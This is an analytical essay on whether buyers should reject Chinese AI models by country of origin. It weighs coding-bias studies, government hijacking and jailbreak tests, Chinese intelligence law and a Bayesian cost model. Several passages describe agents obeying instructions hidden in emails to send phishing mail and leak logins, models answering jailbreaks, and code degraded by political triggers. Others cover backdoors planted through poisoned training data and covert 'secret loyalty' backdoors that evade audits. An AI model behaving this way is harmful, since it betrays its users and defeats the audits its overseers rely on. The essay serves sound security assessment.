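Two American firms have looked for harmful behaviour in Chinese models by varying who the user appears to be. The more careful of the two studies is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and added short descriptions of the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". They tested each model with 30,250 prompts, using 121 configurations and running every prompt five times. They ran the published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the answers.

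Without any trigger words, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike described as almost 50%.

Each configuration had 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 flawed answers. If the baseline also had 250, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 16 points. That range is only a rough guide, because repeated answers to the same task are not fully independent. Tibet was also one of 120 comparisons. Even if none of the differences were real, about six would look statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold, and the most extreme result is likely to overstate the real effect.

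The pattern is more convincing than the single figure. CrowdStrike reported significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans), Uyghurs or Tibet, and topics with so much in common are unlikely to have emerged by chance. In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a web application for a Uyghur group. The application worked but had no real login control, so anyone could open the page for managing users. The researchers found serious flaws every time they repeated the request, but milder ones when they asked for a football fan club's website.

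Another AI model graded all this code. A human checked 85 of its grades and found it 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code, so about eight of those grades were wrong. Such errors would matter little if they were equally common with and without the trigger words.

The comparison with Western models is weaker. CrowdStrike's account includes two Western models and reports that Western models would almost always write code for Falun Gong, while R1 refused in 45% of cases. But it gives the Western models' rates of vulnerable code only for prompts without triggers, so readers cannot tell how much those models' code would also have varied with the customer's description.

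CrowdStrike's researchers thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. They suggested that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line might have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which then affected its work in general. They said they lacked the information to confirm this.

The consulting firm Booz Allen concluded in *What's in America's Code?* (2026) that Chinese models write more vulnerable code when the user appears to work for the US government. In May 2026, it tested four Chinese models and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt mentioned a federal agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had smaller rises, one of 20% and the other of 5%. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

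These figures do not support a conclusion about Chinese models as a group. The changes for the four Chinese models average a 39% rise, but only 8% without Qwen. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that Kimi also had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude's. The study included only one American model, so it cannot separate the effect of being American from the effect of being Claude. If nationality made no difference, the American model would still show the most favourable of the five changes about 20% of the time.

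The technical appendix lists 3,389 test runs, but Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities and attributes the difference to refusals. Refusals can change the average number of flaws per program even if the code itself stays the same. Suppose a model writes five simple programs with one flaw each and five complex ones with three flaws each, for an average of two. If the mention of a federal agency makes it refuse the simple tasks, the average rises to three although no program has got worse. Refusals could also lower the average. The appendix does not give confidence intervals or the number of scored programs in each condition, so a reader cannot work out how much refusals affected the 130% figure, or whether a 5% rise is more than noise.

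One of the study's longer prompts also adds a security instruction, describing the user as an American defence contractor whose code must meet strict security standards. The neutral version is two short sentences that do not mention security, so comparing the two would partly measure how well a model follows that instruction. The headline figures appear to come from a shorter prompt that avoids this problem.

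Booz Allen's evidence on political refusals is stronger, because the firm wrote matching tasks about China and Russia. A model that would help an American agency investigate Russia but not China is clearly reacting to the subject. However, the firm writes that every Chinese model refused the China version in all cases, while its own chart gives DeepSeek a refusal rate of 8%. Help Net Security lists the other rates as 80% for MiniMax, 54% for Qwen and 32% for Kimi, against 2% for Claude.

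Booz Allen acknowledges it has no proof of intentional flaws and calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment. It still recommends banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure. The firm has a financial stake in the subject, since it sells AI evaluation and government technology services, and its report promotes its own testing.

The two studies only partly support each other. CrowdStrike's descriptions of customers included "based in the USA" and "for a government organization", yet the effects it singled out involved topics that Beijing considers sensitive. A useful replication would test several American and European models alongside the Chinese ones, choose the main comparison in advance, and publish the number of refusals and scored programs for each condition. It should also compare how models from each country write code for groups that their own developers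 have trained them to treat with caution. Islamic State would be a good group to start with, because both firms included it in their prompts.

### Hijacking and jailbreaks

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, has published the most systematic comparisons of Chinese and American models. Much of its security work concerns weaknesses that any attacker could use. In agent hijacking, for example, someone hides instructions in an email or document, and an AI agent that reads it follows them instead of doing its user's work. Another example is jailbreaking, in which someone writes a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

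In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and passed on login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

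A Chinese model did much better less than a year later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from the company formerly called Zhipu. Testers used the most effective of 31 public attacks for each task, and none hijacked the model. When CAISI developed new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as closed American ones.

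Part of the remaining gap may come from the difference between open and closed models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights, while the American models in the security tests had additional safeguards that their developers run outside the model. The comparison is fair for a buyer choosing between the two as supplied, but it is a poor measure of how much nationality contributes to the gap. To measure that, CAISI would need to compare Chinese and American open-weight models with the same safeguards.

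CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did, though the rate was still low in absolute terms. In one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 gave such answers 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI found a similar split in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. A company that tests a model only in English could therefore underestimate the problem for its Chinese-speaking customers.

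None of this is evidence of espionage. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford complained that the government's DeepSeek report implied otherwise by calling the company's products "adversary AI". His complaint is fair about the hijacking results, since a model that obeys a stranger's email is a danger to its user whoever made it. But the results also cannot clear a model of hidden behaviour, because a backdoored model could do well on all the tests. The benchmarks CAISI describes for GLM-5.2 measure ability, resistance to hijacking and safeguards against misuse, and its joint work with Britain's AI Security Institute on Kimi K3 dealt only with cyber capabilities.

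### Intent, censorship and ordinary weakness

A deliberate backdoor in a Chinese model would be the strongest evidence for an origin rule, but CrowdStrike's coding results don't look much like one. A saboteur would want the target to keep using the model, but R1 refused almost half the requests that mentioned Falun Gong. A basic check would also catch a flaw that lets anyone manage an application's users. However, the Chinese state has long surveilled Uyghur and Tibetan groups, and a modest rise in flaws is easier to deny than an obvious backdoor. Deliberate sabotage is the least likely explanation of the results, though the data cannot rule it out.

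Even finding a working trigger would not prove intent. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" Trojans, accidental shortcuts that an attacker can exploit much like planted ones. For example, an image model whose training images show cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. To show intent, an investigator would also need evidence such as doctored training files, a witness, or hidden behaviour too specific to have arisen by accident.

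Censorship training explains more of the evidence. R1 also refuses to help with the topics that made its code worse. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports a related pattern inside Qwen2.5-7B, where politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out more than any other group tested, and attributes it to deliberate censorship training. This explanation fits Booz Allen's main result less well, since an admin console for an American agency is not an obviously forbidden subject. But one example in Booz Allen's report suggests a similar mechanism. MiniMax's visible reasoning on a missile-related task referred to a rule against any military work, and the code it then wrote was unusually faulty.

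If censorship is the cause, the developer's country is useful information, because every company that offers AI services to the public in China works under the same content rules. But a buyer can also test for the effect directly by running its own tasks with and without a description of its organisation and comparing the code. A charity that works with Tibetans would have good reason to avoid R1 for programming, while a dental practice in Ohio would probably see no difference.

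The effect can also spread to models that a simple origin rule would miss. CrowdStrike tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and found that it often showed even more extreme biases than R1. Developers outside China also build on Chinese weights. Chang and colleagues found that 27 of the 46 models they examined in NVIDIA's Nemotron family started from Qwen. Nobody has shown that those 27 inherited these biases, but NVIDIA's nationality does not rule it out.

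The simplest explanation for a model's vulnerability to hijacking and jailbreaks is ordinary weakness. A developer that spends less on security will produce a model that is easier to attack, even without any instruction from a government. Chinese developers may on average spend less, in which case origin would help a buyer who knew nothing else. But a buyer can measure these weaknesses, and GLM-5.2's results suggest that they differ considerably between Chinese developers. Buyers who followed a rule that treated GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's 2025 models as equally easy to hijack would ignore better information that CAISI has already published.

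## What Chinese law requires of firms and the record of its use

Tests are least reassuring about a backdoor that a government orders a developer to plant, so a buyer estimating that risk has to look at the government. Chinese law gives the security services broad power to demand help from any company, and a company has few ways to refuse. The state has used its power over firms to censor, to obtain data and to learn about software flaws early. None of the best-known cases establishes that the state compelled a firm to plant a backdoor in an AI model or any other product.

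### The National Intelligence Law

Critics of Chinese technology usually start with the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand "necessary" help from organisations and citizens. Article 8 requires the agencies to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the legitimate rights and interests of individuals and organisations.

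If an intelligence officer asked Moonshot for a foreign customer's account records, Articles 7 and 14 would clearly cover the request. If the officer instead asked Moonshot to train a backdoor into its next model, the company could object that no article mentions altering a product and that Article 8 protects its customers' interests. The officer could reply that the alteration was necessary support. No independent body would have to resolve the dispute before the company complied. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) found no procedure for suspending an improper demand or suing over it.

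With the right documents, officers can also enter restricted premises and examine a company's files. They can requisition its buildings and communications equipment, and install equipment there if necessary. Anyone who obstructs them can be warned, detained for up to 15 days or, if the obstruction amounts to a crime, prosecuted. Companies may report officers who exceed their powers. The law also provides for rewards for major contributions and compensation for losses.

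### Duties under other laws

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires companies that operate networks to give technical support to the police and state security. Tanner thought it could make the Intelligence Law more burdensome, because it gives officials much more specific authority over corporate networks, including proprietary code. This duty was Article 28 until January 2026, when amendments inserted an article on AI before it and changed the numbering. The new article promotes AI research and calls for closer monitoring of risks, but does not add a duty to help the security services.

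The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security officers collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes. It also forbids organisations to give data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without the Chinese government's approval, so a foreign customer who sued a Chinese developer could struggle to obtain evidence.

These laws also affect foreign companies. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned that China's security and data laws give the Chinese government wider legal grounds to access data that US firms hold in China, and may compel those firms' Chinese employees there to help with intelligence work. An American developer with engineers in Beijing therefore has some of the same exposure as a Chinese one, which a rule based on the developer's country would miss.

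A 2021 rule on software vulnerabilities bears more directly on product security. A company that learns of a flaw in its own software or hardware must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rule also bars anyone from passing details of an unpublished flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker. It has an ordinary safety purpose, since the company must also fix the flaw, and it does not require companies to create flaws. But it can give the state a period in which it knows about a weakness that most users do not know about.

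Later data-security regulations add a shorter deadline. Clifford Chance's *China Finally Has Its State Council Level Legislation for Data Security* (2024) describes a duty to report incidents within 24 hours if they affect national security or the public interest, and cautions that officials could interpret both terms differently.

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", and those whose services could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can also require a provider to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works. A Chinese official may therefore be able to obtain the training records that a foreign auditor would need to look for sabotage. The rules let officials influence what a model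 tells the public about politics, but they do not authorise anyone to order a provider to make its model write insecure code.

### Pressure without a formal order

Officials can influence a developer without invoking any of these laws. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a branch in any workplace with at least three Party members, and China's Company Law requires companies to accommodate it. State funds also hold stakes of about 1%, known as golden shares, in parts of some large internet companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Such a stake can come with a board seat, which gives officials information and a voice in decisions. But the presence of a Party branch or a golden share does not show that officials direct a company's engineers.

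State funding may matter more to AI start-ups. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the select committee on China wrote that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes a state-led fund of $8.2 billion for AI start-ups, although it attributes most of the industry's growth to innovation at private firms. A developer that needs more state money has a reason to please officials even without being ordered to.

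But state support also gives Beijing a reason to keep the models trustworthy. The House committees quote an instruction from China's cabinet to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". If foreign users found a backdoor in one popular Chinese model, many would probably abandon the others.

### Can a company refuse?

Lawyers argued this question most fully over Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. In May 2018 Huawei commissioned an opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm. According to the International Bar Association's *Cyber espionage*, Zhong Lun concluded that Chinese law cannot compel Huawei to gather intelligence against its customers' interests. The law firm Clifford Chance reviewed the opinion, which Huawei submitted to the US Federal Communications Commission. The Financial Times reported that Zhang Yesui, a Chinese vice-minister of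 foreign affairs, acknowledged the duty to assist intelligence work but said that China asks its companies to obey local laws abroad.

The text of the Intelligence Law gives the narrow reading some support. Article 7 requires only help that accords with the law, and Article 11 describes the agencies' work defensively, as gathering information about foreign-linked acts that endanger China. It also helps Huawei that Articles 7 and 14 do not contain the phrase "may not refuse", which the 2014 Counter-espionage Law applies to organisations asked for evidence about spying, according to China Justice Observer (2020).

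Other provisions support the broad reading. Article 10 lets the agencies work at home and abroad by whatever methods they need, and Article 2 extends their purpose to economic and social development. Tanner noted that the law does not define "intelligence", gives nobody an express right to refuse, and does not distinguish obstructing an officer from failing to help. *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* (Hoffman and Kania, 2018) compares Huawei's claim that the government cannot compel backdoors with Article 7, which applies to any organisation.

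Specialists in Chinese law disagreed about Huawei's submission. Donald Clarke found the Zhong Lun opinion unconvincing and wrote more than ten pages explaining why, in a note that the web page *Huawei* reproduces. He added that Jacques deLisle, of the University of Pennsylvania Law School, had submitted a statement largely supporting Huawei. Pieke (2019), writing for MERICS, a German research institute on China, objected that Huawei's analysis left out the State Security Law, which he considered the key part of the framework.

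Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* questioned the lawyers' independence because Zhong Lun's managing partner was also a deputy Party secretary. That is a reason for caution but does not refute the opinion. Sinopsis' more damaging criticism is that Huawei described Clifford Chance's review as an independent legal opinion in its publicity in Poland, although the review contains a disclaimer that it is not an opinion on how Chinese law applies.

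The law's May 2017 draft named companies among those with a duty to help, but the final version refers only to organisations and citizens. Tanner took this as a sign that the drafters had to soften it. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a Swedish study of the law, instead thinks they dropped the list so that the duty would cover every kind of organisation. Her reading fits the final wording better, because a company is an organisation. She also argues that nothing prevents the law from covering a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries. If she is right, a developer could not escape it by opening an office in Singapore.

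Writers on AI often skip this dispute. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, quotes Article 7 without the phrase "in accordance with the law", which makes the duty look unconditional. But the phrase would protect a developer only if the developer could enforce it. Carlsson argues that the state's power and long-standing custom make it hard for companies to resist official demands, whatever the statute provides, and that the 2017 law confirmed an existing practice.

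This view is more persuasive. A buyer should assume that a determined security service could make a Chinese developer comply with a demand, even one that a fair court might reject. Article 7 covers every organisation, so a developer without military contracts is not exempt. The legal texts do not show how often the services would want to sabotage a model.

### Data and censorship

Evidence of how Beijing has used its power falls into three grades. The strongest is documented acts, which the company, a court or the Chinese authorities have confirmed or which outsiders can check. The second is allegations by foreign governments that have not published enough evidence for outsiders to verify them. The weakest is inference from indirect signs.

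At least one company has handed user data to the Chinese state. In 2005 a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison for sending a foreign website an account of the Party's instructions to the press. The verdict cited account information from Yahoo, which said it had to obey Chinese law.

The Chinese government has also pressed a company to silence users abroad. In 2020 it told Zoom, an American video-call company, to end four online meetings commemorating the Tiananmen killings. Zoom acknowledged ending three of them and shutting the hosts' accounts, two of which belonged to people in the United States. It later restored the accounts. American prosecutors then charged a Zoom employee in China, alleging that the employee helped the authorities disrupt such meetings and gave them information about users.

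Both companies were American, but they had business or staff in China. This gave the Chinese government leverage over them, which it used against people it regarded as political opponents.

The evidence about DeepSeek's user data is weaker. In April 2025 the House select committee on China reported that DeepSeek, by its own admission, sends Americans' data to China, according to Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report On DeepSeek* (2025). This shows where the data goes, but not whether officials have read it. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* quotes John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, as saying that Chinese developers "could turn over data" if Beijing asked. He said this when he opened an investigation of Airbnb and Anysphere in 2026, and in that statement he did not claim that any developer had done so.

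Censorship is the best documented use of state power over AI developers, because the government publishes the content rules and anyone can question the models. According to Mintz, the select committee found that DeepSeek's chatbot altered or suppressed its answers on sensitive topics in 85% of cases. So Chinese developers train or filter their products to meet a government requirement, and foreign users encounter the results. This censorship is the closest documented parallel to a compelled backdoor, but the requirement is public and its purpose is to control political speech, not to damage the user's systems.

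### Software flaws

In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool that a vast number of programs use. Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains the tool. In December the Chinese industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly informed the ministry. The penalty shows that officials expected more than the rule requires, because the two-day deadline applies to a company's own products and Log4j was not Alibaba's.

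The evidence that Chinese hackers exploit the reported flaws is less direct. In 2022 Microsoft wrote that Chinese groups were using more zero-days, flaws that hackers exploit before the maker has a fix. It judged the increase likely reflected the first full year of the reporting rule. In 2023 researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how vulnerability reports pass from the ministry to other bodies, including the Ministry of State Security, which conducts foreign espionage.

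That inference is reasonable, but other causes could produce the same increase. Chinese hackers might have become better at finding flaws themselves, or Western firms better at detecting their attacks. Stronger evidence would be a case in which a company reported a flaw to the ministry and state hackers then used it before it was fixed, with no sign that they had learned of it elsewhere.

A developer of AI models could help the state in this way without planting anything in them. If it reported a method for reliably hijacking its own model, an intelligence service might learn of the weakness before customers did. It is unclear whether the rule, which was written for software and hardware, covers a weakness in a model's weights.

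### Work for the military

The Pentagon keeps a list of companies that it alleges have ties to the Chinese military. It added Tencent in January 2025, and Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD in June 2026, according to RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026). The American government does not treat these companies consistently. RedState reports that the Commerce Department approved sales of 150,000 AI chips to Tencent companies after the Pentagon listed Tencent.

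The allegations against Zhipu relate more directly to backdoors. The Commerce Department blacklisted it in January 2025 for supporting China's military modernisation through AI research. The House committees devoted an annex of their November 2026 report to Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force, the branch of the People's Liberation Army responsible for cyber operations. A developer that worked closely with military hackers would have regular contact with people who could use a backdoor, and might plant one willingly. The committees also attached a classified annex, so the public cannot judge all of their evidence.

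An accusation against DeepSeek has less public evidence behind it. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened* cites a US official, whom it does not name, who told Reuters that the company was assisting Chinese military and intelligence operations, partly by helping the government get around chip export controls.

A proven military contract would show that a company sells to the army or works with it, which would help a buyer distinguish between Chinese developers. It would not show that the army had compelled the company to do anything or had asked it to alter the models it gives to foreigners.

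### The advisory of September 2026

The NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of copying American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). According to the agencies, the companies have sent American models millions of requests since at least late 2024 and used the answers to train their own. They allegedly got around regional restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", and spread their requests across several providers to avoid detection. MiniMax allegedly tried to convince Anthropic's coding tool that it was a MiniMax product.

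The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This wording presents government awareness as probable, and a government can be aware of copying without having ordered it. In the summary of their findings, the agencies do not claim that Beijing compelled the companies to copy the models or that the companies sabotaged their own models.

At least one detail of the advisory is wrong. According to the advisory, DeepSeek copied several American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 came out in January 2025. DeepSeek might have used GPT-5 for a later version of V3, but that would not fit the stated period. The error does not refute the overall accusation, which may rest on records that the agencies have not published.

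If the accusation is true, the companies concealed their identity and broke American suppliers' terms of use on a large scale, and a buyer could reasonably give less weight to their assurances. But a company that copies a rival's model wants a better product to sell, and that motive gives it no reason to harm its customers.

### Backdoors in products

The American case against Huawei began with a House Intelligence Committee investigation in 2012. The committee concluded that Chinese law would apparently oblige Huawei and its competitor ZTE to cooperate if Beijing asked to use their systems for malicious purposes. It did not conclude that any breach had occurred.

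The most detailed allegation of compulsion is a 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek story, which said that Chinese agents had used bribes and threats to make factories add spy chips to server circuit boards for Supermicro, an American company. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the story, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the denials. The story remains unconfirmed.

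A case from 2020 offers better evidence of a backdoor. A Chinese bank had required a foreign company to install a tax program from Aisino, a Chinese firm with a state-owned parent. The American security firm Trustwave found that the program also installed hidden software, GoldenSpy, which let outsiders run any code on the company's computer. Removing the tax program did not remove GoldenSpy. After Trustwave published its findings, someone quietly sent out a tool that deleted GoldenSpy and its traces. State involvement is an inference from the software's official purpose and its maker's ownership, and Trustwave did not establish who was responsible.

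None of these cases provides public proof that the Chinese state compelled a firm to plant a backdoor. The evidence for AI models is weaker still, since CrowdStrike itself thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, found the House committees "a bit handwavy" about specific risks and said that any AI system might have hard-to-detect security problems. The committees' better argument, supported by the laws and the documented cases of censorship, is that the developers answer to Beijing.

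The lack of a proven case is also weaker evidence than it would be in a more open system. Article 7 would require a developer to keep an intelligence agency's order secret, and few people might need to know about it. Fedasiuk cites research by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute in which as few as 250 doctored documents created a backdoor in a model with 13 billion weights. A few employees with access to the training data could add that many. But secrecy has limits, because foreigners can examine the finished product, as Trustwave did with the tax software.

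In the documented cases, Beijing mostly used its power over firms to control speech and pursue its critics. A buyer who fears sabotage of an ordinary commercial model assumes that Beijing would use the same power for a different purpose. That assumption is more reasonable for a Tibetan exile group, which Beijing already regards as an enemy, than for a hotel chain.

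## When an origin rule beats case-by-case assessment

The exile group and the hotel chain could download the same model, read the same Chinese laws and rightly reach opposite decisions. Unlike a rule that rejects every Chinese model, case-by-case assessment of the particular model, developer and use can treat the two buyers differently, but it costs money and may miss a backdoor. Simple arithmetic shows when each approach does better, although nobody knows the most important number, the probability of hidden harm.

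### Estimating the probability of hidden harm

Let p be the probability that a given model hides a harmful behaviour relevant to the buyer. For a backdoor planted on government orders, five things have to happen: the state wants such a backdoor, it asks this developer for one, the developer complies, the behaviour survives any later training by the buyer or the maker of a derivative model, and the behaviour matters in this buyer's use. Multiplying the five probabilities gives p, provided that each is estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened.

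With invented figures of 25%, 10%, 80%, 50% and 10%, p is 0.001. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider states the actors most likely to tamper with American AI systems, because they have the motive, the money and a record of attacking industrial control systems. States hold back partly because discovery would harm their diplomatic relations and perhaps provoke retaliation. That deterrent should be stronger for a backdoor in a Chinese developer's own release, because people would immediately suspect China. Banerjee and Aarne also think states are currently unlikely to try to degrade AI models, but expect this to change if AI becomes central to weapons.

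In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and, in the same speech, for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Chinese policy has long paired these goals and that the government has not yet decided how to balance them. Sabotaging Chinese models would undermine the goal of encouraging open source, but a government that insists on control may also want some control over the people who use the models.

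Outsiders can observe least about the second step, since any order would be secret, but they can see how developers respond to public pressure. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities after China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. The companies did this while the ban was still a draft. This supports a high estimate for compliance, but only partly, because the companies had their own reasons to worry about misuse and American developers were also restricting their most capable models. Secretly harming their own customers would also be much more serious than weakening a model, even if Chinese law leaves few ways to refuse.

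The fourth figure could be high, since ordinary safety training has failed to remove backdoors that researchers planted. The fifth varies most between buyers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists five conditions that must all hold for a model to leak a secret: access to the secret, a trigger, the authority to act, a permitted route out and someone able to receive the result. Writing insecure code requires fewer. If the exile group put the last figure at 50% instead of 10%, its p would be 0.005. A bakery that put it at 0.1% would have a p of 0.00001.

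The same paper does not multiply its conditions into a single probability, because the studies behind them use incompatible scales and test environments. Multiplying average probabilities can also make a danger look much smaller than it is when the steps tend to happen together. Suppose that a crisis has a 10% chance of occurring, and that wanting, asking and complying each have a probability of 50% in a crisis and 1% otherwise. Each step then has an average probability of 5.9%, and multiplying the three averages gives about 0.02%. The correct answer is 1.25%, about 60 times higher.

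The chain also leaves out backdoors that a state did not order. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1. The text let users bypass the model's safeguards. He needed no help from DeepSeek or Beijing, and someone could do the same to an American developer. This kind of risk raises p, but it also raises the substitute's risk.

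### What zero known cases can show

A buyer could instead start from a base rate, or how often something has happened in a defined class of cases. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026), summarising reporting by Rest of World, reports no publicly documented backdoors in major Chinese models. That is right only for backdoors that a developer planted deliberately, since Pliny's counts under a looser definition. Even under the strict definition, the count would rise to one if an investigator proved that the insecure code CrowdStrike found was intentional.

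Statisticians have a shortcut for a record with no events. If each of n independent cases has probability p, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the solution for a large n is roughly

p = 3/n.

If 300 independent models had all been clean, for instance, the bound would be about 1%.

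The difficulty is deciding what to count. A Bulgarian news article, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* ("China Is Worried about Safety Too"), cites the research firm SemiAnalysis's count of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. The table gives the exact bound for three ways of counting the same clean record.

| What counts as one case | n | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A model | 857 | 0.35% |
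| A developer | 9 | 28% |
| A government | 1 | 95% |

The first row wrongly treats the 857 models as independent. Models from one company share staff, data and often weights, so a company willing to plant a backdoor in one might plant it in several. The second row gives an upper limit on the probability that a developer plants any backdoor, but the developers aren't independent either, because all nine answer to the same security services. If the main uncertainty is what Beijing has decided, there is only one case, and we can infer almost nothing from a clean record.

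The bound is also an upper limit, not a best guess. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event that has not happened in n cases as 1/(n + 2). That is 0.12% for 857 models and 9% for nine developers. The first figure is close to the 0.1% in the invented example, but this agreement is not reassuring because the second figure is about 75 times the first.

A wider class, such as every Chinese technology product sold abroad, would supply more cases, including the tax program that came with GoldenSpy. But telephone masts and accounting software differ from language models in how a saboteur would use them and how an investigator would detect the sabotage. A narrower class, such as Chinese coding models used by defence contractors, would fit better but contain hardly any cases. There is no formula for choosing the right class, but it makes sense to start with developers under the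 same government, because that government is the suspected source of the danger, and to accept that the record is short.

If investigators would find only a fraction d of the backdoors present, the upper bound rises further, to about 3/(nd). With 857 models and a 30% chance of detecting each backdoor, it is 1.2% instead of 0.35%. This assumes that someone has examined all 857 models, but according to SemiAnalysis's tally, only 3.6% of them, about 31, had published safety test results. If those were the only models examined, and each test had a 30% chance of finding a backdoor, the bound would be about 31%. Even that is too low, because most safety tests do not look for backdoors.

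A model's peacetime record is also weak evidence of how it would behave during a war over Taiwan. A downloaded file does not change when relations between governments do, so a crisis in 2028 cannot put a backdoor into weights that a buyer saved in 2026. But it can lead a state to activate a backdoor it planted earlier, and it can make the next version of the model more dangerous. Keeping the old file exposes a buyer only to what the state wanted when the developer trained it, whereas installing every update adds exposure to the state's current aims.

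### What a clean test changes

Suppose a buyer tests the model and finds nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the remaining risk as

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Here d is detection power and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of clean models that the test wrongly flags. The numerator is the probability that a model has a backdoor and passes the test. The denominator is the probability that a model passes, whether or not it has a backdoor.

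With p at 0.001 and f at 5%, a pass on a test with a detection power of 30% cuts the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,360. If detection power is 90%, the risk falls to about 1 in 9,500. If it is zero, the risk rises slightly, because the test removes some clean models and no backdoored ones. A detection power of zero is a realistic possibility, since researchers who designed a backdoor to evade a known scanner beat it every time. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained models to covertly serve a particular party in limited circumstances, and audits that looked only at the models' answers missed this behaviour.

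A failed test is also weak evidence of a backdoor when backdoors are rare. If the test detects 30% of backdoors, only about 0.6% of the models it flags would have one. A buyer may be sensible to reject every flagged model, but should not claim on that basis to have found sabotage.

### Accept, assess or exclude

A buyer can accept a model without special checks, assess it and adopt it only if it passes, or exclude it and use the substitute. Let V be the model's advantage over the substitute, L the loss if the hidden behaviour strikes and c the cost of an assessment. If the substitute is perfectly safe, the expected payoffs are

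accept: V − pL

assess: −c + (1 − p)(1 − f)V + p(1 − d)(V − L)

exclude: 0.

A buyer who accepts always gets V and loses L with probability p. A buyer who assesses always pays c. If the model passes, the buyer gets V if it is clean and V − L if it has a backdoor. If the test flags the model, the buyer uses the substitute and gets nothing extra. An origin rule applies the third policy, rejection, to every model from a country without examining any of them.

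The following figures are illustrative. In each row, p is 0.001, V is $0.5m, c is $0.05m and f is 5%.

| Loss (L) | Detection power (d) | Accept | Assess | Exclude | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | 30% | $0.40m | $0.35m | 0 | Accept |
| $1bn | 30% | −$0.50m | −$0.28m | 0 | Exclude |
| $1bn | 90% | −$0.50m | $0.32m | 0 | Assess |

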